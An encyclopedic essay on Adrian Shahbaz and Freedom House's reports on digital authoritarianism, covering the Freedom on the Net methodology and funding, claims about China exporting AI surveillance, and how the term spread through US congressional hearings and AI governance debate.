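# Adrian Shahbaz on digital authoritarianism and its place in the AI governance debate

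## Shahbaz, Freedom House and the term before 2018

Digital authoritarianism is governments' use of digital technology to censor, watch and manipulate people. The term covers blocked websites and prison sentences for social media posts, as well as practices that depend on artificial intelligence, such as facial recognition in the street and automated scanning of what people write online. In autumn 2018 Adrian Shahbaz, a researcher at the Washington nonprofit Freedom House, published "The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism". The report presented internet policy as a contest between an authoritarian model led by China and an unproven democratic one. In 2023 Shahbaz co-wrote a second report, on AI and repression. People who work on AI governance, which concerns who should make the rules for AI and what they should be, still argue about whether that contest exists as he described it and, if it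 does, what policy should follow.

Shahbaz did not coin the term "digital authoritarianism". Both of his reports were also lead essays of the annual index *Freedom on the Net*, which provided much of their evidence.

### Shahbaz at Freedom House

Before he joined Freedom House in 2013, Shahbaz did research for the European Parliament, the UN's political affairs department and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. By the 2018 report he was research director for technology and democracy, as listed in Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018). The program he built up there monitored human rights online, studied digital threats to elections and campaigned for a free and open internet. So the people who scored governments were also pressing them to change. This is normal for a human rights group, but it is relevant when the scores are used as evidence.

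In April 2022 Freedom House (2022) announced Shahbaz's promotion to vice president for research and analysis. According to a biography from the National Press Foundation, the post put him in charge of all its annual studies and newer work on China's global influence, media freedom and governments' attacks on exiles. He still co-wrote the 2023 report, with Allie Funk and Kian Vesteinsson.

It is unclear what position Shahbaz now holds, or whether he is still at Freedom House. In March 2026, Baker and Vaughan (2026) credited him with input to *Freedom in the World 2026*, and in early June Freedom House's *Our Experts* page still listed him as vice president. By late November, the *Board & Leadership* page listed Yana Gorokhovskaia as director of research and analysis and did not list Shahbaz. Gorokhovskaia may have taken over his duties under a new title.

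### How Freedom on the Net works

Freedom House was founded in 1941 and is best known for *Freedom in the World*, which classifies countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. *Freedom on the Net* uses the same labels to rate internet freedom. Each country gets points on 21 questions, which add up to a score from 0 to 100. Under the *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, a score of 70 or more is Free, 40 to 69 is Partly Free, and anything lower is Not Free.

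The questions fall into three groups. Obstacles to Access is worth 25 points and covers infrastructure, prices, deliberate shutdowns, the market for internet providers and the independence of regulators. Limits on Content is worth 35 and covers blocking, forced deletion, self-censorship, state manipulation of online debate and people's ability to organize. Violations of User Rights is worth 40 and covers the law on speech and how courts apply it, arrests, anonymity, surveillance and violence against users.

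These weights make the index mostly a measure of how governments treat speech and privacy. A hypothetical country with cheap, fast and uninterrupted internet but no points for content or rights would score 25, well within the Not Free range, while one with almost no working internet but perfect marks on content and rights would score 75 and count as Free.

The United States shows how a real score comes about. It got 73 in 2026, as Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports, the same as in the previous edition, when it had lost three points. The total alone does not reveal where the missing 27 points went, but the questions give the events of the year a natural place:

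- **Obstacles to Access:** none of the events that Vesteinsson singles out in discussing the US score belongs here.
- **Limits on Content:** a new law makes platforms take down intimate images that people share without consent. Vesteinsson counts the law as partly a step forward, but it has few safeguards against false reports, which bears on the questions about forced deletion and rights of appeal, worth four points each.
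- **Violations of User Rights:** police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme, and federal authorities prosecuted online journalists who had covered protests in Minnesota. Both bear on the question about penalties for online activity, worth six points. Federal surveillance of activists there bears on the question about monitoring.

A further loss of four points would make the United States Partly Free.

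No question is worth more than six points, which limits the effect of even extreme events. In 2026 Iran cut most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown in the history of the index, but that could lower its score on the question about shutdowns by six points at most. Iran joined China and Myanmar at the bottom because its repression lowered its score on many questions. The authorities imprisoned people for posts, fought the tools that get around censorship, and let providers sell access to the global internet at five times the normal price to customers who consented to surveillance.

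Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018 Checklist of Questions* (2018) uses a scale on which 0 is the best score and 100 the worst, with Free running from 0 to 30 and Not Free from 61 to 100. Freedom House reversed the scale in 2019 to match *Freedom in the World*. Subtracting an old score from 100 converts it to the new scale, and the old bands then match the new ones exactly.

### Who scores, and who pays

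The questions require a good deal of judgment, so the scores depend partly on who answers them. Until 2024 Freedom House recruited at least one outside researcher or organization for each country and trained them in its method. These analysts drafted a report and proposed scores, then defended them at a regional meeting where colleagues criticized and adjusted them. Staff made a final check for consistency between countries. In 2018 the analysts for 23 of the 65 countries asked to remain anonymous, including those for China. This precaution is understandable given the arrests the index records, but it prevents outsiders from looking into the background of whoever scored China, the country at the center of Shahbaz's argument.

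Six donors paid for the 2018 edition: the US State Department's human rights bureau, the Dutch foreign ministry, the New York Community Trust, Google, the Internet Society and Oath, which was then Verizon's media business. Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists ten donors, including the State Department and Google again, as well as Amazon and Verizon. The 2018 acknowledgments call the content "the sole responsibility of Freedom House". The 2023 report makes the stronger claim that donors "do not influence the organization's research priorities, report findings, or policy recommendations".

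The donors still had interests in the subject. The State Department belongs to a government that the index scores and that is a party to the contest Shahbaz described. Google and Amazon had a stake in how governments regulate AI, a main topic of the 2023 report. That report contains some evidence both for and against bias. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson called the Biden administration a global leader on spyware, but they also criticized the United States for considering restrictions on prominent websites and said that overreliance on self-regulation by companies had left people's rights exposed. Critics have taken the charge of bias further, and settling it requires evidence from outside Freedom House.

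The money certainly determined how much Freedom House could measure. The State Department ended its grant on March 4, 2025, as part of a wider freeze on foreign aid, according to Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025). Cooper reports in *The Rare Problem that Crosses Human Rights and National Security* that the research department lost 16 of its 24 staff. Freedom House also had to end its long-standing contracts with researchers, Vesteinsson said in Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*. Citing budget constraints, Freedom House had the remaining staff score all 72 countries themselves for the 2025 edition and consult outside experts on most of them.

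In 2026 Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries, leaving 38. Vesteinsson explains that it chose the remaining countries to preserve a range of regions, regime types and forms of internet control, but does not say why it paused the others. A request for donations immediately follows. This request and the losses of the year before make a shortage of money the likely reason, though Freedom House has not said so explicitly.

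The cut makes some comparisons between years worthless, including comparisons of the share of the world's internet users who live in countries scored Free. That share was 17 percent in 2023, when the index covered 88 percent of users. In 2026 it was 9.1 percent, as Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) note in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*. But the 38 remaining countries hold only about 71 percent of users, a figure Vesteinsson gave at the launch event recorded in Hendrix (2026), *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*. The share of users in countries without a score therefore rose from 12 to about 29 percent. Depending on how free those countries are, the true share of users in Free countries was between 17 and 29 percent in 2023 and between 9 and 38 percent in 2026, so it could have fallen or risen.

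Counts of countries have the same problem to a lesser degree. The 2023 report found that people faced legal consequences for expressing themselves online in a record 55 of the 70 countries it covered. The 2018 edition covered only 65, so some of the growth in such counts could come from the added countries. Following a single country across editions is safer, though Freedom House reversed its scale in 2019 and changed its scoring process in 2025.

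### The term before the report

Writers had already been looking for a name for China's handling of the internet. In 2011 Rebecca MacKinnon, a former Beijing journalist who had moved into internet policy, wrote in the *Journal of Democracy* about China's "networked authoritarianism". She meant a regime that adapts to the internet instead of shutting it out. People discuss many of the country's problems online, call attention to injustices and occasionally affect a policy, while the ruling party stays in control and can punish those who go too far. The average user feels freer than before but has no guarantee of individual rights. MacKinnon was explaining why the spread of the internet had not loosened the party's hold on power. Her concept describes a way of ruling at home, and it does not require AI or a government that promotes its methods abroad.

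By April 2018, the main worry was export. On April 26, about half a year before Shahbaz's report came out, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there, held a hearing whose transcript is titled *Digital Authoritarianism and the Global Threat to Free Speech* (2018). Neither chairman defined the phrase in his opening statement. Senator Marco Rubio talked about censorship, facial recognition in Xinjiang and the planned social credit system, then about the Chinese Communist Party "increasingly exporting its authoritarianism abroad". Representative Chris Smith used the phrase itself, accusing the Chinese government of trying to "enforce and export a digital authoritarianism", which he called a direct challenge to US interests. He listed artificial intelligence as one of several surveillance technologies used against the Uyghurs, a mostly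 Muslim minority.

Rubio and Smith used the term loosely. One of Rubio's examples was an American employee of Marriott who lost his job after "liking" a tweet by a pro-Tibet group, which had more to do with a company's fear of losing the Chinese market than with technology. Smith put China's spending on censorship at $10 billion and the annual US budget for internet freedom at $55 million, and he argued for software that would open holes in China's Great Firewall. He had held a hearing in 2006 titled "The Internet in China: Tool for Freedom or Suppression?" and by 2018 had concluded that the answer was suppression.

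At the hearing, Rubio cited Freedom House's 2017 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, which had ranked China as the worst abuser of internet freedom for the third year running. The first witness was Sarah Cook, Freedom House's senior research analyst for East Asia, who testified that online censorship and surveillance had expanded dramatically since a new cybersecurity law took effect in June 2017. The phrase "digital authoritarianism" was therefore in use around Shahbaz's colleagues before he used it as a title, though the hearing does not show who took it from whom.

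The neuroscientist Nicholas Wright made AI central to the idea of digital authoritarianism in a July 2018 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He used the term for a political system that AI might make a viable rival to liberal democracy. Authoritarian governments had long faced a trade-off, because the free flow of information that helps an economy grow also helps opponents organize. Wright argued that AI could ease this trade-off. A state that could monitor people in detail and predict their behavior could censor selectively and leave productive activity alone, so its citizens would grow richer without gaining power over it. Other governments might then want to copy the system, and Wright expected it to compete with liberal democracy much as rival ideologies had competed in the twentieth century.

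Wright's claim is the most ambitious of these, and in 2018 it was largely a forecast. It comes closest to Shahbaz's report, which appeared a few months later and also described rival models. The resemblance is weak evidence that Wright influenced Shahbaz, since both men were writing about the same country in the same year, when the cybersecurity law and the surveillance of Xinjiang were recent news.

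## Shahbaz's argument: two models of technology, and AI as an amplifier

Wright had predicted that AI would make authoritarian rule competitive. Shahbaz's October 2018 essay focused more on how one government's methods spread to others, and most of its evidence concerned events that had already happened. It opens *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018), which Mai Truong, Jessica White and Allie Funk helped research and write. Shahbaz wrote that a "cohort of countries" was moving toward digital authoritarianism by embracing the China model, his phrase for extensive censorship combined with automated surveillance.

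### How the China model spreads

Shahbaz starts with China's controls at home. The cybersecurity law of 2017 put all internet policy under one agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The law also required companies to register users under their real names, stop banned content immediately and keep data about Chinese users in the country. Hundreds of directives followed, nearly one every two days. In Xinjiang, the authorities used facial recognition to monitor the Uyghur population, and as many as a million Muslims may have been held in internment camps, many of them for peaceful online activity.

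Shahbaz saw Xinjiang as a preview of the planned social credit system, which would rate people's trustworthiness from their behavior online and offline. He distinguished that system from Sesame Credit, a voluntary scheme run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Much reporting had confused Sesame Credit with the state's blacklists, which kept millions of people off planes and trains. Sesame Credit gave high scorers perks such as hotel rooms without a deposit, though the authorities could demand its data.

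In October 2017 Xi Jinping offered China's way of governing as "a new option" for other countries. Shahbaz argued that Beijing then began to promote it actively, partly through training. That November, officials from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's international infrastructure program, attended a two-week seminar on managing cyberspace. They visited a company whose products monitor negative public opinion in real time and steer it with "positive energy". Vietnamese officials had attended a training in April 2017, and the next year Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law that closely mimics China's. Shahbaz conceded that it is not always clear what happens at these sessions, and his main evidence that the training influenced Vietnam's law is that the law came afterward.

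Chinese companies also sold equipment. Shahbaz worried about telecom networks because Chinese intelligence might read the traffic. In January 2018, for example, security staff at the African Union reported that computers in its Chinese-built headquarters had sent confidential data to Shanghai every day for five years. AI surveillance also gives the buyer power, because it helps the local police find people.

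Shahbaz counted each kind of link among the 65 countries in the index. Sorting his list by the rating each country received that year makes it easier to judge how much the counts support his argument:

| Link with China, January 2017 to October 2018 | Free (15 countries) | Partly Free (30) | Not Free, excluding China (19) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials or media figures attended training | 2 | 20 | 14 | 36 |
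| Chinese companies installed telecom equipment | 9 | 18 | 11 | 38 |
| Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance | 2 | 11 | 5 | 18 |

Telecom equipment reached about three-fifths of the countries in each category, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. That count mostly reflects the commercial success of companies like Huawei and is poor evidence that a political model was spreading. The training count fits the argument much better, though Beijing may simply have invited governments it already got along with. AI surveillance was most common in Partly Free countries, where the contest Shahbaz described was presumably still open, but Germany was also on the list. None of the counts shows whether the exports made any country more repressive.

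Beijing also used access to the Chinese market to put pressure on foreign companies, without needing foreign governments to adopt its rules. Delta, United and American Airlines gave in to demands to list Taiwan as part of China on their websites. The Cyberspace Administration blocked Marriott's website and app after a customer survey listed Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Macau as countries, and restored them after the company affirmed China's territorial integrity. Mercedes-Benz apologized for quoting the Dalai Lama on Instagram.

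Governments in at least 17 countries passed or proposed laws restricting online media, supposedly to combat "fake news" and manipulation, and 13 countries prosecuted people in 2018 for spreading false information. Egypt began requiring anyone with more than 5,000 social media followers to get a license from its media regulator. Shahbaz traced this tactic to Russia, which in 2014 had made blogs with over 3,000 monthly visitors register as media outlets. By his own evidence, then, several governments supplied such methods, though China supplied the most.

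Shahbaz's argument is strongest as one about supply and demand. Many governments already want more control over what people say online, so Beijing does not have to persuade them. They can get a model law, a training course and the equipment from China, while Shahbaz saw American leadership declining. He concluded that if democracies did not promote their own principles with equal determination, digital authoritarianism would become "an inescapable reality almost by default".

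### CloudWalk in Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe was one of seven countries with all three kinds of link, and its deal with the Chinese company CloudWalk illustrates a part of the argument specific to AI. According to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*, the framework agreement covered a national facial recognition database, security at airports, railway stations and bus stations, and a financial services network. Zimbabweans learned of the terms from a Chinese outlet, the Global Times, according to the media-freedom group MISA Zimbabwe (2018).

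Facial recognition software learns to tell people apart from large numbers of photographs. If most of the photographs show Chinese faces, it will tend to make more mistakes with African ones. Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* reports that CloudWalk's chief executive, identified only as Yao, said technologies tailored to Asian and black faces differ considerably with respect to bone structure and features as well as color, and that closing the gap would take enough data. As Shahbaz described the deal, Zimbabwe would send CloudWalk biometric data on millions of its people. Unlike an ordinary export, such as a router, this one would help the company make its next product more accurate. CloudWalk could then sell that product to other African governments and perhaps get more data from them, and the Chinese police would also benefit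 from the better software.

The deal is better evidence of CloudWalk's motives than of its results. In May 2018 the company was still training its software on data it had collected itself while it waited for Zimbabwe's database, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. According to The Engine Room's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, the government later realized what the data were worth to China and demanded a better deal, which led CloudWalk's competitor Hikvision to make an offer. Because the government bargained over the price, it is hard to describe Zimbabwe as a passive recipient of a foreign model, although the people whose facial data were for sale had no say. In *Algorithmic Coloniality*, Travers uses interviews and surveys with Zimbabwean experts to analyze the arrangement as a possible case of exploitation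 and dispossession, terms that emphasize who profits from the data more than which political system wins.

### What Shahbaz asked of democracies

Parts of the 2018 essay read like a story of two camps. One section is headed "China remakes the world in its techno-dystopian image", and Shahbaz called Beijing's efforts an existential threat to the open internet. But he also criticized democratic governments at length. The US Congress had renewed Section 702, a surveillance law under which agencies routinely collect Americans' communications while searching for foreign targets. The United States and its four closest intelligence partners were pressing companies to provide access to encrypted messages. Italy had ordered telecom operators to keep phone and internet records for up to six years, despite a ruling by the EU's highest court against such rules.

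Germany is a less obvious example. Its social media law set fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that did not remove "obviously illegal content". Shahbaz objected that companies would have to interpret dozens of German speech laws themselves and delete posts without a court's approval. Germany's aim was very different from Beijing's, but it too was leaving censorship decisions to private companies.

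Shahbaz was equally wary of how authoritarian and democratic governments would use AI. He compared it to nuclear science and said it would inevitably reach governments that want to use it for authoritarian ends. Democracies "will face temptations as well", he added, because AI is useful for commerce and national security. He wanted every national AI strategy to include a public assessment of its effects on human rights. This concern would apply even without China, because a democratic government could build an abusive surveillance system with software from its own companies.

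Shahbaz recommended trade controls, and sanctions on technology companies that enable abuses, but he said the best way to stop digital authoritarianism is to prove that there is "a better model for managing the ..." He offered two partial examples: the EU's data protection law, which he faulted for exempting national security, and Estonia's data-sharing system, which notifies people when government agencies look at their files, except during investigations.

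A few years later he put even more weight on problems within democracies. In the George W. Bush Institute's *The Internet Expands Freedom of Expression — If We Keep the Net Free*, an interview given after the 2021 edition of the index, he said China "offers a model to many authoritarians and would-be authoritarians". But he also warned of Americans' admiration for illiberal politicians in Russia and Central Europe, and called for more resilience against authoritarian movements at home. His idea of a democratic model also went beyond regulation. He praised the EU for its thoughtful regulation, but said WhatsApp had done more for privacy than any government regulation by encrypting the messages of over a billion users.

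### The 2023 report: AI as an amplifier

By 2023 chatbots had made AI the main subject. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson described AI as an amplifier that makes existing government repression "easier, faster, cheaper, and more effective". They covered the year to May 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and some of their evidence is about tools that were still crude.

The mechanism is clearest in censorship. A law can order platforms to use automated filters, or set a deadline for removing banned posts so short that only a machine could meet it. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson found laws of one kind or the other in at least 22 of 70 countries. In early 2023, for example, Indian authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Under Indian rules, one such order obliges large platforms to scan automatically for further posts that share the film. The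 government does not have to find the copies itself, and users may not realize that it is behind the removals.

This invisibility matters because censorship usually does rulers some political damage. The report describes a "digital dictator's dilemma", in which a ruler has to weigh the benefits of control against the public anger it causes. Precise, barely noticeable removal provokes less anger, much as Wright had predicted in 2018. The figure of 22 countries does not measure how far this has gone, because it includes both Vietnam, which gave platforms one day to remove "toxic" content and explicitly demanded that they use AI, and Nigeria, where it was unclear how far the authorities were enforcing a 48-hour deadline. Blunt methods were also spreading. A record 41 governments blocked websites, and Iran cut off internet service when mass protests overwhelmed its advanced censorship system.

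Chatbots posed a new problem for censors, since users may learn from a chatbot trained on the global internet what their government has suppressed. China told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT out of their services and required Chinese chatbots to promote "core socialist values". Baidu's chatbot Ernie would not answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Chatbots could weaken censorship or strengthen it, depending on who controls their training data and output.

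AI reduces the labor that surveillance requires, because software can search social media for signs of dissent and match protesters' faces against large databases, work that once required many officers. It can also infer sensitive facts that people never disclosed. The report notes that police normally need grounds to suspect someone before they investigate, whereas a system that monitors everyone treats everyone as a possible wrongdoer. People who know they are being monitored may censor themselves. AI surveillance had been prominent in 2018, but the report gives no count of the countries that use it. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023), a summary published the day after the report, discusses only censorship and disinformation.

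Generative AI reduces the cost of producing disinformation. At least 47 governments already used commentators to manipulate online debate, and a market of firms for hire had developed alongside them. These networks could distribute AI-generated material. The report found that people had used AI-generated text, images or audio to distort political or social issues in at least 16 countries. Before Nigeria's election in February 2023, a manipulated recording seemed to implicate an opposition candidate in vote rigging. The existence of such fakes also makes it easier for politicians to deny that real recordings are authentic. An official in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu dismissed leaked recordings of himself as machine-made, but independent researchers found at least one of them authentic.

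Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson thought that 16 was probably an undercount, because it is difficult to prove that AI made something. The figure also covers more than authoritarian governments. In one American example, accounts affiliated with the campaigns of Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis shared AI-generated content against each other. Nor does the figure measure how many people were fooled. A pro-Beijing campaign with invented newsreaders, for example, was of poor quality and reached few viewers. Freedom House also had to correct the online edition of *Freedom on the Net 2023* (2023), which had wrongly named the AI company Synthesia as the creator of a fake Venezuelan news broadcast. Synthesia's clients had made the broadcast with the company's tool.

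The report gives one sentence to existential risk, the possibility that future AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The three wrote that the debate about it should not overshadow the ways in which AI was already undermining internet freedom. They were making a claim about priorities and did not argue that the risk was small. Their evidence has no bearing on its size. Their point is strongest if political attention is scarce, so that time spent on future dangers leaves facial recognition unregulated. It is weaker where one rule would address both present and future harms, as some of their proposals would. Independent audits and more transparency about how companies design and test AI could help regulators worried about catastrophic misuse as well as those worried about discrimination.

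Their proposals started from the failure of self-regulation on social media, where platforms had just dismissed many of the people who worked on safety and elections. They argued that "technology cannot be a substitute for governance" and called for binding law that would require human rights assessments, explanations of automated decisions for the people affected, and a way for those people to appeal to a human. They wanted the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation, to require labels on AI-generated media and ban facial recognition, predictive policing and real-time biometric identification. In the United States, they asked Congress to reform or repeal Section 702 and to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. They also wanted human rights groups involved from the start.

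The 2023 report changed the contest of models in two ways. It presented China, the EU and the United States as three early examples that other policymakers might follow on AI, with the EU's law as a possible global model. Freedom House also found copying in the other direction, with leaders of less free countries often justifying repression by pointing to what democracies do. That was one reason the three authors opposed a US ban on TikTok, even though they saw serious security and human rights concerns in its Chinese ownership.

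### Data flows and US trade policy

In September 2024 Shahbaz brought the argument to a House subcommittee on trade. A year earlier the US Trade Representative had withdrawn support for cross-border data flows at the World Trade Organization. Shahbaz (2024), in *Protecting a Free and Open Internet*, warned that this could embolden governments that require companies to store data about residents on local servers. Governments often present such laws as protecting privacy or security, but the laws put the data within reach of the country's security agencies. Russia, which has banned criticism of the war in Ukraine, requires companies to collect and store users' data and hand them over to the security service on request.

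He asked Congress to press for the free flow of data, consider trading partners' human rights records and keep funding tools that get around censorship. He said that when the United States is absent from international institutions, authoritarian governments can more easily push their "models of digital authoritarianism". The plural differs slightly from 2018, but he still called for the United States and its allies to offer an alternative.

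The testimony is persuasive about Russia and China, where local storage plainly helps the security services, but it is weaker as a general case for open data flows. Data that leave a country often go to the United States, and Shahbaz did not mention Section 702, which is aimed at foreigners and which he had criticized in both reports. He did ask for laws to make technology companies more transparent, but his five recommendations would have given little reassurance to a European worried about American surveillance.

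### The 2026 report: barriers on all sides

The index's emphasis has since moved further toward democracies. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025) described escalating constraints on online expression in democracies. The 2026 report, written by Vesteinsson alone, opens with governments "across the ideological spectrum" erecting new barriers to information and speech. Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries covered and improved in 8. Georgia fell from Free to Partly Free.

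One pattern, which Vesteinsson calls digital isolation, is still distinctly authoritarian. Besides Iran's shutdown, his main example is Russia, which drew up a list of approved services that providers should keep running while the rest of the internet is down. A new Russian law also lets the security service shut down the internet once Vladimir Putin issues a decree. Kyrgyzstan gave a state-run company a monopoly on international internet traffic. None of these measures needs advanced AI, and Vesteinsson does not present them as Chinese exports.

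Both democracies and repressive governments are pursuing age checks. By June 2026, policymakers in 10 of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or implemented them for social media or other nonpornographic content. In December 2025, Australia became the first to ban social media for people under 16, and platforms deleted around 5 million accounts. In one early survey, 85 percent of children under 16 said they were still using social media. Turkey's parliament then passed a bill to ban social media for children under 15, with age verified only through a government identity portal. This would tie accounts to real names in a country that routinely jails people for criticizing the president. The bill has the same stated purpose as Australia's law but would be far more useful for identifying government critics.

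The United States' score has also fallen, from 78 in 2018 on the present scale to 76 in 2023 and 73 now. Vesteinsson attributes the latest drop to continuing restrictions on civic space.

On AI, Vesteinsson finds that governments have recently favored narrow rules over comprehensive ones, and he supports several of these rules' aims. Britain extended its law against nonconsensual sexual images to people who make them with AI tools, and Australia applied its age checks to some chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. India now requires prominent labels on AI-generated content, which he welcomes, but the same rules give platforms 3 hours, down from 36, to remove anything the authorities flag. This is the mechanism described in the 2023 report, but the shorter deadline leaves platforms almost no time to check whether a post is journalism or satire.

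A case in Mexico shows how a law against AI fakes can become a tool of censorship. The state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to use AI to imitate a person's image or voice without permission, or to intentionally spread AI-generated disinformation, with an exception for journalism. In May 2026, authorities there arrested two online journalists, apparently because they had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

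## How the term spread through US policy and the AI debate

By 2020 "digital authoritarianism" was a common phrase in Washington, and much of what people wrote about it resembled Shahbaz's report. This alone is weak evidence of his influence, because Rubio and Smith had used the phrase before him, at the Congressional-Executive Commission on China in April 2018. Footnotes and copied figures are better evidence, and they show his influence most clearly in a 2020 Senate staff report, which also made one of his weaker claims sound much stronger.

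### A dispute about export

In May 2019 the House Intelligence Committee began a long inquiry into China with a hearing on the country's digital authoritarianism. Adam Schiff did not define the term in his opening statement as chairman, *China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2019). He applied it to the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI and facial recognition to control the population, above all in Xinjiang, and to the sale of similar equipment abroad. Huawei had installed "safe city" systems, which link street cameras to police command centers, in at least 46 countries. Schiff said such exports help other governments emulate Beijing's model and encourage support for it. Shahbaz had argued much the same, but Schiff took his evidence from Human Rights Watch and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The opening statements in the committee's transcript, *China's Digital Authoritarianism*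 (2019), mention Freedom House only as the former employer of one witness, Christopher Walker.

The witnesses disagreed about what the problem was. Samantha Hoffman, who had co-written the Australian report, preferred the term "tech-enhanced" authoritarianism, because the technology serves aims the party has had since around 1980. A smart city can both ease traffic and help the police suppress dissent, and she thought it was a mistake to treat these uses as separate.

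Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Cornell, accepted the term but rejected the claim that Beijing was deliberately exporting its system. In *Testimony by Jessica Chen Weiss, Cornell University* (2019), she argued that local politics determine how governments use Chinese equipment. Ecuador, for example, had bought a surveillance system from China but had too few staff to watch the footage. The government that came to power in 2017 began investigating the system's abuses and invited the *New York Times* to inspect its records.

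Schiff asked whether it mattered for US policy if Beijing was spreading authoritarianism on purpose. Weiss said it mattered a great deal. If China were bent on destroying democracy, containment might be the right response, but she thought its motives for selling the technology were mainly economic. In that case, containment would harm the United States and could turn China into the enemy Washington feared. She recommended making democracy work better. Walker replied that secretive deals do damage whatever Beijing intends, since journalists and officials in the buying countries often know too little about China to judge the deals. Both could be right, but Walker's point supports training those journalists more than it supports containing China.

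Schiff seems to have kept the same view. In later remarks at Cornell, quoted by War on the Rocks, he called China "perhaps the greatest threat to democracy" because it develops tools of oppression at home and exports them.

### What a Senate report took from Shahbaz

The link to Freedom House is partly through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, Polyakova and Meserole (2019) defined the term as authoritarian regimes' use of digital information technology to "surveil, repress, and manipulate domestic and foreign populations". They used two of Shahbaz's counts, the 18 countries with Chinese surveillance systems and the 36 that had sent people to Chinese trainings, and credited him in a footnote. They described China as the supplier of choice for "illiberal regimes", but the count of 18 only partly supports this, because most of those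 countries were rated Partly Free.

Polyakova and Meserole also described a second model, Russia's. The Russian state blocked less than China did and relied more on repressive laws, access to telecom traffic and the intimidation of internet providers. Because this approach is cheap, they expected it might eventually suit more governments than China's system. Their account of the Russian model relied on a chapter by Robert Morgus in a 2018 volume edited by Nicholas Wright. Wright's own essay on AI and rival political systems had come out before Shahbaz's report.

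In July 2020, Democratic staff working for Senator Robert Menendez used the definition in a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report, *The New Big Brother*. They credited it to Polyakova and Meserole but dropped the words "by authoritarian regimes". Taken literally, the new version would also cover a democracy that spies on its own citizens, although the staff applied it mainly to China. They also repeated Shahbaz's description of the China model almost word for word, and cited him.

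They also cited him for the claim that governments whose officials attend Chinese trainings "frequently return home to pass cybersecurity laws very similar to those in China", with a footnote naming Vietnam, Uganda and Tanzania. Shahbaz had connected a training to a similar law only in Vietnam. He wrote that restrictive laws in Uganda and Tanzania had followed increased activity by Chinese companies and officials, but he did not mention a training in either case or say that the laws resembled China's. Even if all three cases supported the claim, three countries out of 36 would hardly justify the word "frequently".

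The report's case studies are more informative. In Venezuela, the Chinese company ZTE helped build the database and payment system behind the Fatherland Card. According to employees of the agency that ran it, the database recorded people's medical history, social media presence and party membership, and whether they had voted, but not how. The government then required the card for medicine, subsidized fuel and pensions. People who depended on those benefits could hardly refuse it, and they had reason to worry that their records might be used against them. Kyrgyzstan withdrew from a $60 million Huawei "safe city" project in March 2018 and hired a Russian company for a similar system that November. Its government evidently cared more about getting cameras than about following a Chinese model, as one would expect if Weiss is right.

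Menendez's staff also worried about who writes technical standards. Chinese representatives held about a fifth of the leadership positions in two standards organizations, enough to give China influence but not control. They held 8 of 39 positions in the 5G standards groups of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and 11 of 58 in a separate industry partnership.

Their recommendations began with 5G: a federal research center, an industry consortium, money for radio networks and a White House coordinator. These proposals fit poorly with their statement that Chinese commercial success in a free market is not necessarily a national security concern. They also proposed a Digital Rights Promotion Fund for activists, nonprofits and think tanks, presumably including groups like Freedom House.

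### AI and the survival of dictatorships

Meanwhile, academics were asking whether AI helps dictators stay in power, a question Shahbaz had mostly left aside. In "The Road to Digital Unfreedom", published in the *Journal of Democracy* in January 2019, Steven Feldstein argued that AI changes whom a ruler has to trust. Traditional repression requires large numbers of police, soldiers and informants, any of whom might refuse orders or turn on the regime, while AI surveillance needs fewer people.

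Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst, raised a similar concern at the 2019 hearing. He said authoritarian governments fall when the army decides not to fire, and that China's surveillance tools are meant to contain crises before they spread. If so, AI can protect a regime without replacing soldiers, by making it less likely that they will have to choose whether to fire. Feldstein's article came out about two months after Shahbaz's report, so the two were probably working on the subject at the same time. Polyakova and Meserole cited both.

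Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright (not the Nicholas Wright of the 2018 essay) tested the idea with statistics in "The Digital Dictators", a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years after that, and that regimes with more digital repression faced a lower risk of protest. These regimes also tortured and killed more opponents, so the technology apparently added to violence rather than replacing it. The three recommended that the United States compete with China over surveillance technology and set a better example at home.

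Their evidence is a correlation. A rich state with a competent bureaucracy can buy better surveillance, but it would probably last longer even without it. Still, the evidence concerns the technology's effects, which counts of Chinese exports don't measure. It came from political science data on regimes and protests, so the overlap with Shahbaz is best treated as resemblance rather than influence.

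### From an AI commission to the Biden administration

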